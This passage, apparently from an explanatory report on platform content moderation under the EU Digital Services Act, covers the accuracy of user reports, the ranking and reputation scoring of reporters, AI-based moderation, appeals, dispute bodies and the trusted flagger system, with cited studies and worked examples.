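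Reviewers also reject reports that are correct. HateAid's *Rights without reach* (2025) covers 301 posts and comments that lawyers selected as highly likely to be illegal, such as incitement to hatred and criminal insults. HateAid reported them to five platforms between April 2024 and July 2025. In both years the platforms removed fewer than half after a simple report, and complaints and outside dispute proceedings raised the total to only 57%. If inaction were taken as proof that a report was mistaken, more than half of these reports would have been counted as wrong at the first stage. The sample is not representative, and a lawyer's opinion isn't a court's verdict, but the lawyers are very unlikely to have been wrong about half of their cases.

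In the same study, removal rates varied widely by platform. X removed about 67% of the reported items after a simple report, while YouTube removed 38% in 2024 and 28% in 2025. YouTube never communicated a decision on about half of the reports in 2024 and a third in 2025. Facebook's removal rate fell from 65% to 41% between the two years, after Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. HateAid found that Facebook left up insults in 2025 that resembled ones it had removed the year before. The law had not changed, and nothing suggests that HateAid's lawyers had become less careful.

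Human reviewers also disagree about what counts as harmful. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), people judged whether each of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled was safe or unsafe. They agreed with about 90% of the labels that software had applied, mostly to sexual or violent images, but with 67% of the "intolerant" labels and 51% of the "rude" labels, which Bluesky's staff apply by hand. Part of the gap is a matter of definition, because a rude post can be safe. Many user reports concern similar posts. Of 1.99 million harassment reports in 2025, Bluesky placed 1.86 million in a general category that includes a great deal of rudeness that breaks no rule.

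Appeals reveal some of the platforms' mistakes, though mainly those that affect people who post. In 2025, Tumblr received nearly 16,000 appeals from users about their own content or accounts and granted more than 40% of them. People who had reported something sent 314 appeals, but 303 of these did not concern an earlier decision. Tumblr rejected ten of the remaining eleven and granted one. If reporters hardly ever contest a rejection, a platform has little chance to learn which reports it wrongly rejected. Outside dispute bodies overturned 52% of platform decisions in more than 1,800 cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, as Stieffatre reported for the news service Agence Europe. People tend to take only the decisions they consider wrong to such a body, so this rate is weak evidence about ordinary decisions.

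Reports can give reliable information about a platform even though the people who send them are unrepresentative. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by Meta employees, treats confirmed reports as a minimum count of the violations a platform missed. Each time a platform removes an item only after somebody reports it, the platform acknowledges one miss. The total number of misses must be at least the number of these removals, however few people report and whoever they are.

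Successful appeals set a minimum for wrongful removals in the same way. In the paper's example, a platform removes one million items and reverses 47,000 of those removals on appeal, so its error rate is at least 4.7%. If it had promised at most 3%, it broke that promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were themselves mistaken. The method requires the reversals to concern the same batch of decisions, and reviewers to apply the same standard to the same evidence. Agarwal and colleagues note that outsiders usually can't run this check, because the Digital Services Act neither defines accuracy nor requires platforms to announce a target in advance.

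Snapchat's published figures allow a rough estimate of the share of violations that its software finds without users' help. In the second half of 2025, Snapchat took 3.61 million actions after its software detected a violation and 6.86 million after user reports. If every action after a report dealt with something the software had missed, the software found about a third of the violations that Snapchat acted on. Yet Snapchat told the EU that its automated moderation had a recall above 0.9. The company may have calculated recall only for items that the software examined, some users may report a post before the software gets to it, and one violation can lead to several actions. Even so, a recall above 0.9 can't describe the share that the software finds without users' help.

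The same figures help explain why Snapchat listed far more actions after legal notices in the EU's public database than in its own EU report. Most moderation on Snapchat starts with a user. In Europe, a region larger than the EU, Snap took 2.35 million actions after ordinary user reports and 0.73 million after automated detection. The database shows a broadly similar split between notices and own-initiative actions, so Snap probably did file ordinary reports there as notices.

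### Wrong accusations of AI use

Hardly any data exist on how often reports accusing someone of using AI are correct. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found three platforms, DeviantArt, TikTok and YouTube, that explicitly ask users to report inappropriate AI-generated content. DeviantArt tells users to report it with the same button as any other breach, which makes these reports hard to count separately. Bluesky counted 2,020 reports of sexual deepfakes among nearly ten million reports in 2025, but doesn't state how many were correct.

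The EU's public database doesn't show how accurate user reports are. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) counted 153 million statements of reasons under the type "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms initiated most of these restrictions themselves, rather than acting on reports from users or trusted flaggers. The label also doesn't mean that a platform restricted an item because it was AI-generated.

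Suppose 100 of every 1,000 clips are fake, and viewers report every clip that looks fake to them. If they are as skilled as the reviewers who judged crisis footage for Liang and colleagues, they would report 60 of the fakes and 253 of the 900 real clips. Precision would be 19%, even though fakes are ten times as common here as violations were in the worked example.

Second opinions also help much less. These viewers are only about twice as likely to suspect a fake clip as a real one, so each independent flag roughly doubles the odds that a clip is fake, whereas a flag on abuse multiplied the odds by 25. Reaching 83% precision would require five viewers to all call a clip fake, and only 8 of the 100 fakes would meet that requirement. Real reports should be more precise than this because most people who vaguely suspect a clip don't report it, but nobody seems to have measured how much more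 precise.

The best evidence on how crowds err comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum where people ask whether AI made an image or video. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) found that members mistook real content for AI-generated content more often than the reverse, and that this mistake became more common as the year went on. Members read one another's reasoning before answering, which can correct individual mistakes but also lets one confident error spread. The study also cites research on 140 Reddit art forums, where users' suspicions sometimes went beyond the evidence.

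Artists have particular reason to worry, since a picture alone may contain nothing that proves a person drew it. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes how a Chinese online community for commissioned art deals with accusations of AI use. An accused artist can take part in an "AI duidu", which combines a livestreamed drawing session with a wager. Other members judge the result by watching the artist work instead of searching the finished picture for flaws. This is probably better evidence than any opinion about the image, but it puts the burden on the artist, who has to draw in public because someone else was suspicious. A platform could hardly demand this of everyone whose work is reported, and it would not work for news footage.

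X's Community Notes, short corrections that users write and other users rate, show that a crowd can do better when it has to give reasons. According to *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026), AI-generated posts receive fewer notes than other misleading posts and receive them later, but raters agree more often once a note exists. Contributors increasingly cite AI-assisted analysis as evidence. This may make individual notes and reports more accurate, but it makes them less independent. If five users put the same photograph through the same faulty detector, the platform receives five matching reports that together provide about as much evidence as one.

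## Sorting and deciding reports

Five reports of one photograph need only one decision, so a platform that opens five cases wastes four reviews. It can avoid this by merging reports before ranking them. It then passes them to a person or a program, decides, explains the decision and hears any appeal. The law leaves most of the choices in this process to the platform.

### Merging duplicates

Reports are easy to merge when they point to the same post. The platform opens one case, and a reviewer sees the post once with all the reasons given beside it. Reports about copies of a video at different addresses are harder to merge, because software has to recognise the copies and may confuse a scam with a news item that shows the scam.

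Merging reports can go wrong even when they concern the same post. Suppose a photographer reports a nude picture as a copyright infringement, and the woman in it reports it as an intimate image shared without her consent. If the platform merges the two reports and a reviewer closes the case after rejecting the copyright claim, nobody considers her complaint. A platform can prevent this by merging only reports that allege the same breach, and by reopening a case when a later report brings new evidence. It must also record who sent each notice, because Article 16 of the Digital Services Act entitles every sender to a decision.

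### Choosing the order

Reviewing the oldest report first is simple, and no report waits forever, but a death threat can wait behind a thousand spam complaints. Platforms can instead rank reports by how severe the alleged harm is, how many more people the item will reach, and how likely the report is to be right.

Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, value the removal of a false story as the number of people who would eventually see it minus the number who already have. Moderators can rank reports by multiplying this value by the chance that each report is right. An advert that is 80% likely to be a scam and would get 10,000 more views scores 8,000. One that is 95% likely to be a scam but would get only 200 more views scores 190, so reviewers should take the less certain case first.

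Ranking reports by reach works badly for harm to one person. A threat in a private message reaches only its recipient, and an intimate picture can ruin someone's life even if only their colleagues see it. A platform can put such reports in a separate queue where reach doesn't count. Whoever sets the weights in the ranking makes a value judgement for everybody about how many views of a scam are as bad as one threat.

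If reports arrive faster than reviewers clear them, a strict ranking also leaves some low-ranked cases waiting indefinitely. The Act requires timely decisions on those notices too. The platform can add points for each hour a case has waited, or reserve some reviewers for the oldest cases. Trusted flaggers' notices within their field must still take priority over the rest.

The best description of how people work through such a queue comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community (called a subreddit). *Think about it like you're a firefighter* (Bajpai and Chandrasekharan, 2025) surveyed 110 of these volunteers, who looked after 408 subreddits. Reddit's queue combines posts that users reported with posts that automatic filters caught. Of the 106 moderators who used it, 56 worked through the list in order for at least part of their work. Some started with the newest items because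 those discussions were still active, and others with the oldest because that seemed fairer.

The moderators disagreed about whether to handle human reports first. Some put them ahead of filtered posts because they saw them as a better sign of real trouble. Others started with the filtered posts, because a wrongly filtered post stays invisible until a moderator releases it. One moderator advised newcomers to take human reports first but described doing the opposite. A few looked for clusters of reports, which often pointed to problems throughout a thread.

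More than 84% of respondents at least sometimes left the queue to look for context, such as the surrounding conversation or the author's history, which affects estimates of how long a review takes. One moderator cleared a queue of up to 150 items in under ten minutes, or about four seconds each, which is too little time to read a thread. Nearly three quarters of respondents had handled the same report as a colleague. This was usually rare, but moderators of large subreddits complained that it wasted time they needed for a backlog.

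Several respondents asked for ways to spot abusive reporters, such as grouping related reports or showing information about who sent them. Bajpai and Chandrasekharan invited moderators of 1,400 subreddits, and 110 people responded. They were probably more engaged than most moderators, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Staff reviewers at large companies work under different conditions, and much less is known about how they choose.

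### Scoring the reporters

The chance that a report is right depends partly on who sent it. Reporter reputation is a score based on how a person's past reports turned out, and it sets how much weight a new report gets. A person's hit rate is the share of violating items they flag after seeing them, and their false-alarm rate is the same share for harmless items. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the factor by which one flag from that person multiplies the odds of a violation. This factor was 25 for the ordinary users in the earlier example.

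Multiplying many factors is awkward, so the algorithm adds their logarithms instead:

item's score = log(base odds) + log(hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate) for each person who reported it

In base-10 logarithms, a score of 0 means a violation is as likely as not, 1 means odds of ten to one in favour, and −2 means odds of a hundred to one against. If 1% of items break the rules, every item starts at about −2.

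The platform also needs a starting estimate for people with no record. In this invented example, it treats everyone as if they had already flagged 5 of 10 violating items and 2 of 100 harmless ones, then adds their real record to those counts.

| Reporter | Violating items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Estimated hit rate | Estimated false-alarm rate | Ratio | Points per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
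| Anna | 35 of 40 | 2 of 900 | 80% | 0.4% | 200 | 2.30 |
| Ben | 15 of 40 | 198 of 900 | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Cleo | no record | no record | 50% | 2% | 25 | 1.40 |

Suppose Anna and Ben both report an advert. Its score is −2 + 2.30 + 0.30 = 0.60, which means odds of about four to one, or an 80% chance that the advert breaks the rules. Three other people, each with a record like Ben's, report a second advert. Its score is −2 + (3 × 0.30) = −1.10, which means a chance of just over 7%. Ranking by the number of reports would put the second advert first. It would take eight independent reporters like Ben to outweigh Anna alone.

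After the reviewer decides, the platform updates the counts. If the first advert breaks the rules, Anna's hit rate rises from 40 out of 50 to 41 out of 51, which hardly changes her weight. If the advert is harmless, her false-alarm count rises from 4 to 5 in about 1,000, and her ratio drops from 200 to 160. One rejected report reduces her influence by a fifth because she had so few false alarms before. Ben's ratio barely moves in either case.

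Estimating these rates directly requires knowing which items people saw and left alone, and whether those items broke the rules. A platform can avoid this by using the share of a person's reports that reviewers upheld. In the long run, two thirds of Anna's reports are correct, which is odds of 2 to 1. Dividing by the base odds of 1 to 99 gives 198, nearly the same ratio as before. But the base rate must be for the material that person sees, because somebody who spends all day in a group full of scams will have most reports upheld without being especially perceptive.

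Tschiatschek and colleagues built a fuller version of this method, called Detective. It allows for people who scroll past a story without judging it, so that their silence doesn't count as a vote for the story. Each day it picks a limited number of stories for an expert to check and uses the verdicts to improve its estimate of each user's two rates. In tests on a public set of Facebook data, learning those rates was crucial to using flags well.

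How much a platform gains from tracking reporters' reputations depends on whether their accuracy is stable. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) found that on the question-and-answer site Yahoo Answers, the number of flags users sent correlated with the number that proved valid, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. These correlations are weaker evidence of accuracy than they look, because they would be perfect if everybody were right exactly half the time. Tschiatschek and colleagues also cite research on fake accounts at LinkedIn, which found that only a small number of users had a lasting skill at spotting them. Reputation may therefore help most with a small group of frequent reporters and do little for everybody else.

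### New reporters and wrong decisions

In the example, Cleo's first report carries far more weight than Ben's, although Ben has sent more than 200. Ben could gain influence by opening a new account, one of the simplest ways to manipulate such a system. The platform could start newcomers at a ratio of 2 instead, but then a first report from a woman who has just found a fake nude picture of herself would carry almost no weight. She is the person best placed to know that she never consented. For harms of this kind, it makes more sense to review every report, whatever the reporter's reputation.

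Elsewhere the platform has to use some reviews to learn about newcomers. Detective does this by drawing each user's rates at random from the range that fits their record, instead of always using the best estimate. Anna's range is narrow, so her weight hardly changes from day to day, but Cleo's is wide, so her reports sometimes go near the top, and the expert's verdict then shows how reliable she is.

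Wrong decisions are a more serious problem, because the algorithm treats every decision as correct. In 2025, 47% of HateAid's lawyer-checked reports led to a removal. Suppose a platform upholds the same share of a lawyer's reports when 95% of them are correct. The true odds that a report is correct are 19 to 1, but the odds calculated from the platform's decisions are about 0.9 to 1. The platform would then give the lawyer's reports about a twentieth of the weight they should have. They would wait longer, and some might never reach a reviewer who could correct the record.

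This may affect some languages more than others. The Slovak association digiQ asked Appeals Centre Europe, an independent dispute body, to review posts that platforms had not removed. Most contained hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or that had never been assessed, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 (Appeals Centre Europe, 2026). Where the Centre could review the post, it disagreed with the platform 84% of the time. A Slovak user who had reported the same posts would have a record much like Ben's, and a reputation system would then make the platform even less likely to notice its mistakes in Slovak.

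To limit the damage, a platform can update scores only from decisions that a second reviewer has confirmed, and restore a reporter's score when an appeal succeeds. It can send a random sample of low-ranked reports to experienced reviewers. It can also hide reporters' scores from reviewers, who may otherwise uphold a report because the reporter has a high score, and so raise that score further. Keeping a separate score for each subject would stop someone's good record on scams from adding weight to their political reports, where Enock and colleagues found that people favour their own side.

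### People or models

Once the cases are in order, the platform has to choose who or what decides them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now read a post together with the rules and judge whether it breaks them. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model that receives an instruction, the policy, the post and details of the account, such as its biography, follower count and recent posts. The model returns a label (violation or not), a probability and the reasoning that led to the label.

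A platform can use the probability to choose the cheapest way to handle each report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human review costs €0.50, wrongly removing an advert costs €5 and leaving up a scam costs €20. If the model gives an 80% chance of fraud, automatic removal has an expected cost of 20% × €5 = €1, so a human review is cheaper. At 90% the two cost the same, and above that the platform should remove the advert automatically. Below 2.5%, leaving the advert up has an expected cost of less than €0.50, so it can stay, and people review everything between 2.5% and 90%.

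The calculation depends on the probability being accurate. If one in five adverts that the model rates as 95% likely to be harmful are actually harmless, the platform will make many wrong removals that nobody checks. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tries to solve this by training a second model to predict, from the first model's output, when the first model's verdict is likely to be wrong. In tests with four families of models (Gemini, GPT, Llama and Qwen) on two moderation datasets, this method did better than existing ways of estimating uncertainty.

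Models can also help with the cases that people still decide. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of research, recommends automating easy cases and using models to write explanations for hard ones, for example by pointing reviewers to the relevant policy clause. This should save time, but a reviewer who reads a fluent argument for removal before looking at the post is no longer judging it independently.

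Among companies that have described their plans in similar detail, Meta is moving fastest. In *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI*, Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and referrals to the police. By June, models had taken over about half of the company's requests for human review, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). People still handled most appeals. Meta aimed to cut human review of some types of content by more than 90% by the end of the year, as The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) also reported.

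Meta's published error figures are comparisons with its own staff. In early tests, a system for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught twice as many violations as the review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the company told the *Guardian* in November that its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. Without the human error rate, these figures don't show how often the systems are wrong. If people are wrong in 10% of cases, a system that makes 13% fewer mistakes is wrong in 8.7%, and if people are wrong in 30%, it is wrong in about 26%.

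Meta employees gave the *Guardian* a much worse account, describing systems that removed permitted posts and struggled with nuance, particularly outside English, while some teams had shrunk to half or two thirds of their former size. Meta rejected the criticism. Both accounts may be accurate, since a system can beat people on average and still do worse in smaller languages, where few reviewers remain to notice. Meta said in March that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Language models make it easy to cover more languages, but accuracy in each one needs separate testing, and Meta hasn't published figures by language.

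### How ordinary notices fare

HateAid also recorded how long platforms took to decide on its reports. In 2024, TikTok processed 62% of the reports in exactly 30 minutes. Many of the others took an exact multiple of half an hour, such as 1 hour 30 minutes or 1 day 7 hours 30 minutes. In 2025, the share processed in exactly 30 minutes fell to 36%. People don't work at such regular intervals, so software must control at least part of the process. The timing alone doesn't prove that software made the decisions, since TikTok might send reviewers' decisions on a timer.

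TikTok's own transparency report says that software first checks legal notices against the platform's rules, and that a person considers the law only if the software finds no breach. The Act requires TikTok to disclose its use of automation in this first check, but HateAid never received such a disclosure.

The evidence against X is weaker. X decided 30% of the reports in less than ten minutes, although it states in its transparency report that people oversee all of them. But a person can judge a short insult in that time if the queue is short. Facebook and Instagram rarely decided within an hour, which HateAid took as a sign of manual review.

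X decided fastest and also removed the most, so faster decisions weren't necessarily worse. But software may explain why, in 2024, TikTok gave no decision for at least three months on 71% of reports about "algospeak", in which people disguise abuse with emojis or unusual characters that readers understand but filters miss. There were about 30 reports per platform per year on average, so differences between platforms could partly be due to chance.

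The category a reporter chooses can affect a platform's decision more than what the image shows. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted AI-made nude images on X and reported some as copyright infringements and the others as non-consensual nudity. X took down the images reported for copyright and left up the others. The images were of the same kind, so their content can't explain the difference. Under US copyright law, platforms risk liability if they ignore a valid notice, and at the time no comparable federal law covered intimate images. The United States has since given platforms 48 hours to remove such images. The copyright form was also a poor substitute for victims, since the person in a picture often doesn't own the copyright.

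Many users never find out why a platform decided as it did. YouTube sometimes emailed HateAid to ask for details that were already in the original report, and took 23 days to respond after one such exchange. TikTok and X confirmed receipt without a reference number, so someone who sent several reports couldn't tell which confirmation belonged to which report. That makes it hard to show a court that the platform knew about the content.

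Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, received more than 2,000 complaints about possible breaches of the Act in 2025 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Most were about poor explanations of decisions or reporting systems that were hard to use. The regulator opened 26 proceedings, up from four by the end of 2024, according to heise online's *DSA Report*. It can't act directly against most of the largest platforms, which are based in Ireland, so it passed 237 cases to the Irish regulator.

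### Appeals

An appeal lets the platform reconsider a decision, and it is almost the only way a wrong one comes to light. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions inside the platforms, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Most of these appeals came from people whose own posts or accounts the platform had restricted.

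People who report content do much worse. HateAid filed 134 internal complaints, most of them against decisions to leave illegal content online. These complaints succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025. On Facebook the rate fell from 37.5% to 6%, and on Instagram from 33% to zero. Meta became much faster, deciding more than 90% of the 2025 complaints in under three days, but it nearly always confirmed its first decision. YouTube offered no complaint procedure for reported comments, and X offered none for reports under its own rules.

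The Act forbids platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone. TikTok processed 76% of HateAid's 2024 complaints in exactly 30 minutes each, and the processing times were even more uniform than for the original reports. If software alone decided these complaints, TikTok broke this rule, which is stricter than the duty to disclose automation.

Users can take a case on to an outside dispute body for free. The platform must take part in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. Appeals Centre Europe, which checks decisions against the platforms' own rules, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit. It reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59% of these.

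| Type of dispute | Decisions after reviewing the content | Platform overruled |
|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Content left up, all grounds | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Content left up, hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Content left up, misinformation | 310 | 31% |
| Content left up, fraud and scams | 45 | 80% |

These overturn rates, like those of other dispute bodies, are weak evidence about ordinary decisions, especially because campaign groups experienced in choosing strong cases submitted many of the hate speech disputes. Differences in the rates between subjects are more informative, though people may also choose their cases differently by subject. The low rate for misinformation is consistent with Snap's figures, in which reports of false information rarely led to action. The high rate for scams is based on 45 cases,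 but it suggests that platforms leave up adverts that their own rules forbid, even after somebody has reported them.

In 72% of its decisions, the Appeals Centre ruled for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. The user formally wins a default decision, but the platform doesn't learn from it whether its judgement was right.

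Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, report an even higher rate for User Rights, a German dispute body that employs some of them. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded in 2025, and in 72.1% of those in which it examined the legal merits. TikTok's handling matched the body's recommendation in almost 90% of cases, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. The threat of an outside review can also lead a company to reconsider, as platforms did in 35.8% of completed cases before User Rights ruled.

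Outside dispute bodies can't correct moderation mistakes in bulk. Users file roughly 80 million internal appeals a year, more than 3,000 for each dispute that reached the Appeals Centre, the best-known of nine such bodies. The bodies' decisions are more useful as a sample of a platform's mistakes, if the platform uses them to improve its models, reviewer guidance and reporter scores.

They are also slow. The Appeals Centre took 65 days on average, and half of HateAid's 50 proceedings before four bodies had no decision after 90 days. In March 2026 the media organisation International Media Support disputed TikTok's decision to leave up a video about the war in Ukraine, in which someone had used AI to fake a newsreader's words. The Appeals Centre ruled that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content. The video was still online in mid-April, and International Media Support had noticed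 many similar ones.

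## Appointing and supervising trusted flaggers

A platform that rates reporters by how often it agrees with them can undervalue people who report violations it fails to recognise. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides whether an organisation is reliable enough to be a trusted flagger, and platforms must prioritise notices from the small group that qualifies. According to the European Commission's public list, Slovakia's media regulator made digiQ, the Slovak association that took neglected hate speech to Appeals Centre Europe, a trusted flagger for illegal speech on 31 March 2026. Platforms must now prioritise its notices in that field, regardless of how they rated its earlier reports.

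### From application to revocation

Public bodies, non-profit groups and companies can all apply, but individuals can't. The applicant must have its seat in the EU, and it applies to the Digital Services Coordinator of its own country. It has to meet three conditions:

- particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content;
- independence from every provider of online platforms;
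- diligent, accurate and objective work when it sends notices.

The Act requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms, but it does not expressly require them to be independent of governments or of industries that profit from content removal. The duty to be objective may cover some of these cases. Much of the argument about trusted flaggers comes from this gap.

Regulators rely largely on documents to check whether applicants meet the conditions. In Belgium, BIPT's *Trusted flaggers list of supporting documents for application* includes articles of association, proof that the signatory can bind the organisation, a mission statement and, for applicants new to flagging, an explanation of why they want the status. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán (2024), requires a questionnaire with supporting documents and a signed declaration, and may ask for more after reading them.

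The regulator awards the status for particular kinds of illegal content, and the status is valid across the EU. A platform based in Ireland must give priority to reports from a flagger that Lithuania's regulator approved, and the Irish regulator has no say. This duty applies only to services that spread content to the public, so it doesn't cover private messages, and small companies are generally exempt.

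Trusted flaggers use the ordinary Article 16 notice. The platform must decide on it without undue delay, but may still conclude that the content is lawful. Each flagger must publish an annual report on how many notices it sent to each company, what they were about and how the company responded.

If a platform has information that a flagger sent a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, it must pass the evidence to the regulator that awarded the status. If the regulator sees good reason to investigate, the flagger loses its priority during the investigation. The regulator can also investigate on its own initiative or after a complaint from someone else. Only the regulator can revoke the status, and it must do so if the organisation no longer meets the conditions, but it has to hear the organisation first.

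The Act doesn't define a "significant number", which matters more as flaggers automate. An organisation that is wrong in 2% of cases makes 10 mistakes in 500 notices and 4,000 in 200,000. It is equally careful in both cases, but the 4,000 mistakes cause far more trouble for the platform and the people whose posts it reported.

### Who holds the status

National regulators had appointed 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, such as the financial supervisors of Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal, which flag scams. None of the 90 is an EU agency or a law enforcement body.

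The first trusted flagger was a Finnish copyright organisation, which received the status on 7 March 2024, less than three weeks after the Act took full effect. The European Commission's list shows 19 awards in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 11 in the first three months of 2026. Ten of these 71 organisations were Italian. Spain and Poland had none, and Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their European base, had one. The table shows how many of the 71 are listed under each of seven fields. Many are listed under several, so the numbers overlap.

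| Field | Trusted flaggers, end of March 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 25 | Central Bank of Ireland |
| Illegal speech | 25 | HateAid, Germany |
| Cyber violence | 25 | CERT.LV, Latvia |
| Protection of minors | 23 | ECPAT Sweden |
| Intellectual property | 23 | Stichting BREIN, Netherlands |
| Cyber violence against women | 8 | Permesso Negato, Italy |
| Civic discourse and elections | 5 | Debunk EU, Lithuania |

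Trusted flaggers specialise in kinds of illegal content, so none has AI-generated content as its field. A flagger for scams can report an investment advert featuring a fake politician, and one for cyber violence can report a fake nude picture. It's harder to see who would report a harmless deepfake whose only violation is a missing label.

The European Commission's *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* (2026) found 47 voluntary schemes alongside the legal one, according to Radel-Cormann's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (2026). Platforms ran 31 of them, civil society groups 12 and government organisations four. The schemes most often covered intellectual property, cyber violence, the protection of minors and violence against women, and organisers often chose members by reputation. The study relied on desk research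 and interviews, so it may have missed informal arrangements.

Meta's Trusted Partner Programme and YouTube's Priority Flagger programme are open to experts in any area. Unlike the legal scheme, voluntary schemes can cover breaches of a platform's own rules and include groups from outside the EU.

### The Commission's draft guidelines

Article 22 doesn't specify how much faster platforms must handle trusted flaggers' notices or what regulators should ask of applicants. On 29 May 2026 the European Commission proposed answers in its *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026). The guidelines explain how the Commission interprets the law and are not binding, but BVDW (2026), the German digital industry association, expects regulators and auditors to treat them as a benchmark.

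The Commission wants platforms to process trusted flaggers' notices faster on average than other notices about the same kind of illegal content. It says the most urgent cases, such as threats to life, should come first whoever reported them. It also wants platforms to keep processing times balanced across different kinds of content. BVDW opposes this balancing requirement, arguing that too many layers of priority would make them all nearly meaningless.

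BVDW also objects to the average, since a few difficult cases can distort it, and proposes the median. Suppose a platform decides nine trusted notices in one hour each and a tenth in 191 hours. The average is 20 hours and the median is one hour. If every ordinary notice takes 15 hours, the platform fails the test on the average and passes on the median. But a platform judged only on its median could leave nearly half of its trusted notices unanswered without affecting the result, so a regulator would need both figures.

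Both measures are relative, so they guarantee little on a platform that handles all reports slowly. A platform whose software decides ordinary reports within half an hour may have the opposite problem, because a lawyer reading a flagger's detailed notice will probably take longer.

The Commission recommends that platforms give trusted flaggers a staffed contact point, dedicated channels, two-factor authentication or digital certificates, and an API (an interface through which a flagger's software can submit notices and retrieve decisions). BVDW replies that the Act requires none of these and that many smaller platforms have received few or no notices from trusted flaggers. It is right about the Act, which requires only suitable "technical and organisational measures". But trusted flagger status is of little use to an organisation that has to fill in 300 forms to report 300 copies of the same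 scam video.

Secure identification also matters because anyone who takes over a trusted flagger's account, or convincingly impersonates one, gets the same priority treatment. BVDW therefore wants platforms' duty to prioritise an organisation's reports to begin only when it appears in the Commission's public database. It also wants the Commission to alert platforms whenever an organisation gains or loses trusted flagger status, or its status changes. At present platforms have to check for themselves.

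#### Quality, mistakes and automated notices

The Commission expects trusted flaggers to submit precise, substantiated notices within their field, and insists that platforms assess each one independently. *Joint submission from Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) and ARTICLE 19* (2026), written by the two free speech organisations, calls for the guidelines to acknowledge that platforms may check priority notices less thoroughly. Less thorough checking is plausible, because a reviewer under time pressure has good reason to defer to an approved expert, but the submission gives no figures.

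They also object to the idea that a good notice may let a platform recognise the same content as illegal in other member states. A symbol or an insult can be a crime in one country and lawful in another. An Austrian flagger's expertise in Austrian law is little help to YouTube in judging content under Danish law, even though the flagger's notices have priority in both countries.

Under the draft, organisations can demonstrate expertise through automated tools if people oversee them. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, wants the Commission to add that AI tools for detection and analysis count as evidence too. The quality of the notices depends heavily on how people oversee such a tool. Suppose, with invented figures, that a flagger's software scans 100,000 adverts, of which 1,000 are scams. It catches 800 scams and wrongly picks out 1,980 honest adverts. If staff spend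 two minutes checking each of the 2,780 results, they need about 93 hours and can send roughly 800 good notices. If they check only a sample and send everything, about seven out of ten notices are wrong, and all the notices are handled before ordinary users' reports.

BVDW suggests that regulators make recognition depend on proven notice quality, partly to prevent floods of automated or faulty notices. That would be a sensible initial check, but an organisation can adopt a tool for sending notices in bulk once it has the status. The Act does not limit how many notices a flagger may send, so the regulator then has to rely on annual reports and complaints from platforms.

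The draft's reporting template would make those reports more useful. For each notice, flaggers would list the law they invoked, whether the platform disputed the notice and what action it took. Readers could then tell which notices a platform had rejected with reasons and which it had ignored. Only the reasoned rejections are evidence against the flagger. The Commission also recommends that platforms mark statements of reasons when a trusted flagger prompted the restriction. This might help explain the gap between YouTube's own count of such restrictions and the EU database's.

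When a flagger makes too many mistakes, the regulator must investigate and let it respond before revoking its status. Euroconsumers wants regulators to distinguish a first concern from repeated failures and to give flaggers the findings, the reasons and reasonable time to answer. These safeguards protect a small organisation from a platform that wants to be rid of it. The German internet industry association eco asks in *Trusted Flagger* (2026) for clarity about what platforms can do when a flagger sends many incorrect notices. Eco has an interest on both sides, because it represents internet companies and has for 30 years run a complaints office that forwards reports to them.

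The Commission took comments until 10 July and planned to adopt the guidelines in the second half of 2026 (European Commission, *Targeted consultation*, 2026). It apparently had not adopted them by early December. Jahangir still described the text as a draft on 18 November, and the European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings the national regulators together, did not mention it in the summary of its 19 November meeting.

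### Companies as flaggers

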